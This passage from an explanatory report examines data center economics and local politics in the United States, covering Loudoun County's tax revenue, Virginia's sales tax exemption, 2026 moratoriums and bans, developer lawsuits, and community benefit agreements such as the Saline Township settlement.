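Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. They provided 31 percent of the county's revenue in fiscal 2023, according to the December 2024 report by Virginia's legislative audit commission. More recently they have paid the county close to $900 million a year, or about $2,000 per resident. The money helps pay for schools and has let the county lower its property tax rate for homeowners.

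Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their computers and other equipment. The audit commission found that the exemption was worth $928 million in fiscal 2023. It was worth about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to later state estimates.

The two taxes go to different governments. Suppose a company installs $1 billion of computers in Loudoun. The county has taxed computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. The table assumes that the county values the computers at 50% of their price in the first year, and that this share falls by 10 percentage points in each of the next four years.

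| Tax on $1 billion of computers | Amount | Effect of Virginia's rules |
|---|---|---|
| County property tax, over five years | $62 million | Loudoun collects it |
| State sales tax, 4.3% | $43 million | The state gives it up |
| Local sales tax, 1% | $10 million | Loudoun gives it up |
| Regional sales tax, 0.7% | $7 million | Northern Virginia's transportation fund gives it up |

Loudoun has a net gain of about $52 million, while the state budget, which serves all Virginians, forgoes $43 million. A county with no data centers bears part of the exemption's cost but collects no data center property tax. Virginia's school funding formula slightly offsets this imbalance because it gives less state aid to wealthier places.

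The exemption costs the state less if the company would have gone elsewhere without it. In 2019 the audit commission estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not otherwise have come to Virginia. If that is right, repeal would also cost Loudoun much of its revenue. But in 2024 the commission estimated that the state had recovered only 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up.

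Local Progress, a network of left-leaning local officials, argues in *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) that tax breaks drain public budgets and that the promised benefits rarely arrive. Loudoun's experience contradicts the second claim, at least for local revenue. The criticism is stronger where a county waives its own property tax, since that revenue is usually the largest benefit it can expect. A typical large data center in Virginia employs only about 50 people once it opens, although construction can employ up to 1,500 at its peak.

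Property tax on computers is also an unsteady source of income. In the example, it falls from about $21 million in the first year to $4 million in the fifth unless the owner buys new equipment. A county that uses the money for permanent expenses, such as teachers' salaries, depends on companies to keep replacing their computers.

Some governments have begun to reconsider tax breaks. Arizona put a three-year hold on new sales tax breaks for data centers in June 2026. As part of the plan described earlier, Microsoft has promised not to ask for lower local property taxes.

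### Moratoriums and bans in 2026

By October 2026, roughly 300 to 500 American local governments had paused or banned new data centers. The high figure comes from ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In September, Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) counted 270 places that had adopted a moratorium since January and 25 that had extended one. Adhikari works for GatherGov, which sells data on local meetings and used an AI model to classify them.

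Earlier counts were much lower. The National League of Cities had found 76 attempts by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Every count probably misses some attempts, because there are thousands of local governments and no central register. Headlines can also mix proposals with decisions. For example, GatherGov's figure of 632 places includes many that had only ordered a study.

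Most moratoriums last 6 to 18 months, to give officials time to write rules on issues such as noise and water. A few places have gone further. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362.

States have been more cautious about moratoriums. In July, New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature had passed a pause on those above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* explains that Mills supported a temporary moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in Jay. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), that project had strong local support.

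Electricity costs are a common reason for these measures but apparently not the main one. In the meetings Adhikari studied, water came first, followed by strain on the grid, noise and diesel fumes. Supporters of Monterey Park's ban said it would protect air, drinking water and health, and also prevent effects on electricity and water rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*.

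A local ban keeps a data center's noise and generators out of town, but residents can still pay for the network upgrades if the data center moves to the next county and the same utility serves it. The town also gives up the tax revenue.

Protesters in Johor, Malaysia, have objected more to construction dust, noise and water than to grid charges. In November 2025 the state government said it would stop approving the types of data center that use the most water.

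Developers have challenged several American moratoriums in court. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after two weeks when a company sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The company later dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. In North Carolina, a developer is suing Chatham County over a planned 750 MW site. The developer says it spent more than $11 million on the site and argues that it already had the right to build.

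So far the moratoriums have barely slowed construction. SemiAnalysis examined projects one by one and found that about 2.3 GW of the 21 GW planned in areas with moratoriums would probably face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The analysis leaves out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator. Many local measures don't cover the planned sites, or come after the developer has its permits. They may have more effect on projects not yet announced.

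Some communities still want data centers. Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against a one-year moratorium after a long public hearing, News From The States reports.

### Community benefit agreements

A town that accepts a data center can ask for a community benefit agreement in addition to taxes. This is a contract in which the developer promises payments or limits, such as money for a fire department or a maximum noise level. The developer signs it with a local government or residents' groups, and they can enforce it, unlike a public pledge.

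One of the larger recent settlements followed a lawsuit against Saline Township, Michigan. In September 2025, the township refused to rezone farmland for a data center, and the developer, Related Digital, sued. They settled the next month. Related Digital agreed to pay about $14 million: $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. It also accepted limits on noise and water use.

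That is a lot of money for a rural township, but only about 0.2 percent of the $7 billion the project was then expected to cost. A town that might lose in court negotiates from a weak position, and a small town may not know what other towns have received. Brookings recommends using moratoriums to gather information and negotiate such agreements. There is little evidence yet on how well developers keep their promises over the decades a data center may operate.

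Data centers are most likely to benefit a town that collects full property tax and has spare grid capacity and a site suited to heavy industry. The site of an old mill, for example, may already have a large grid connection and few close neighbors. A data center there can replace lost tax revenue without requiring a new power line across farmland. A town is much less likely to benefit if it waives the tax and has homes beside the data center's generators.

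Communities that have a transmission line but no data centers usually don't benefit from the taxes or the agreements. Carroll County would host part of the Piedmont line, but the data centers in Loudoun pay their property tax to Loudoun. Under a plan Britain announced in March 2025, households within 500 meters of new transmission lines would get up to £250 a year off their electricity bills for ten years. If a 67-mile line had 2,000 households that close, the discounts would total at most £5 million over the ten years, which is small compared with the cost of the line.
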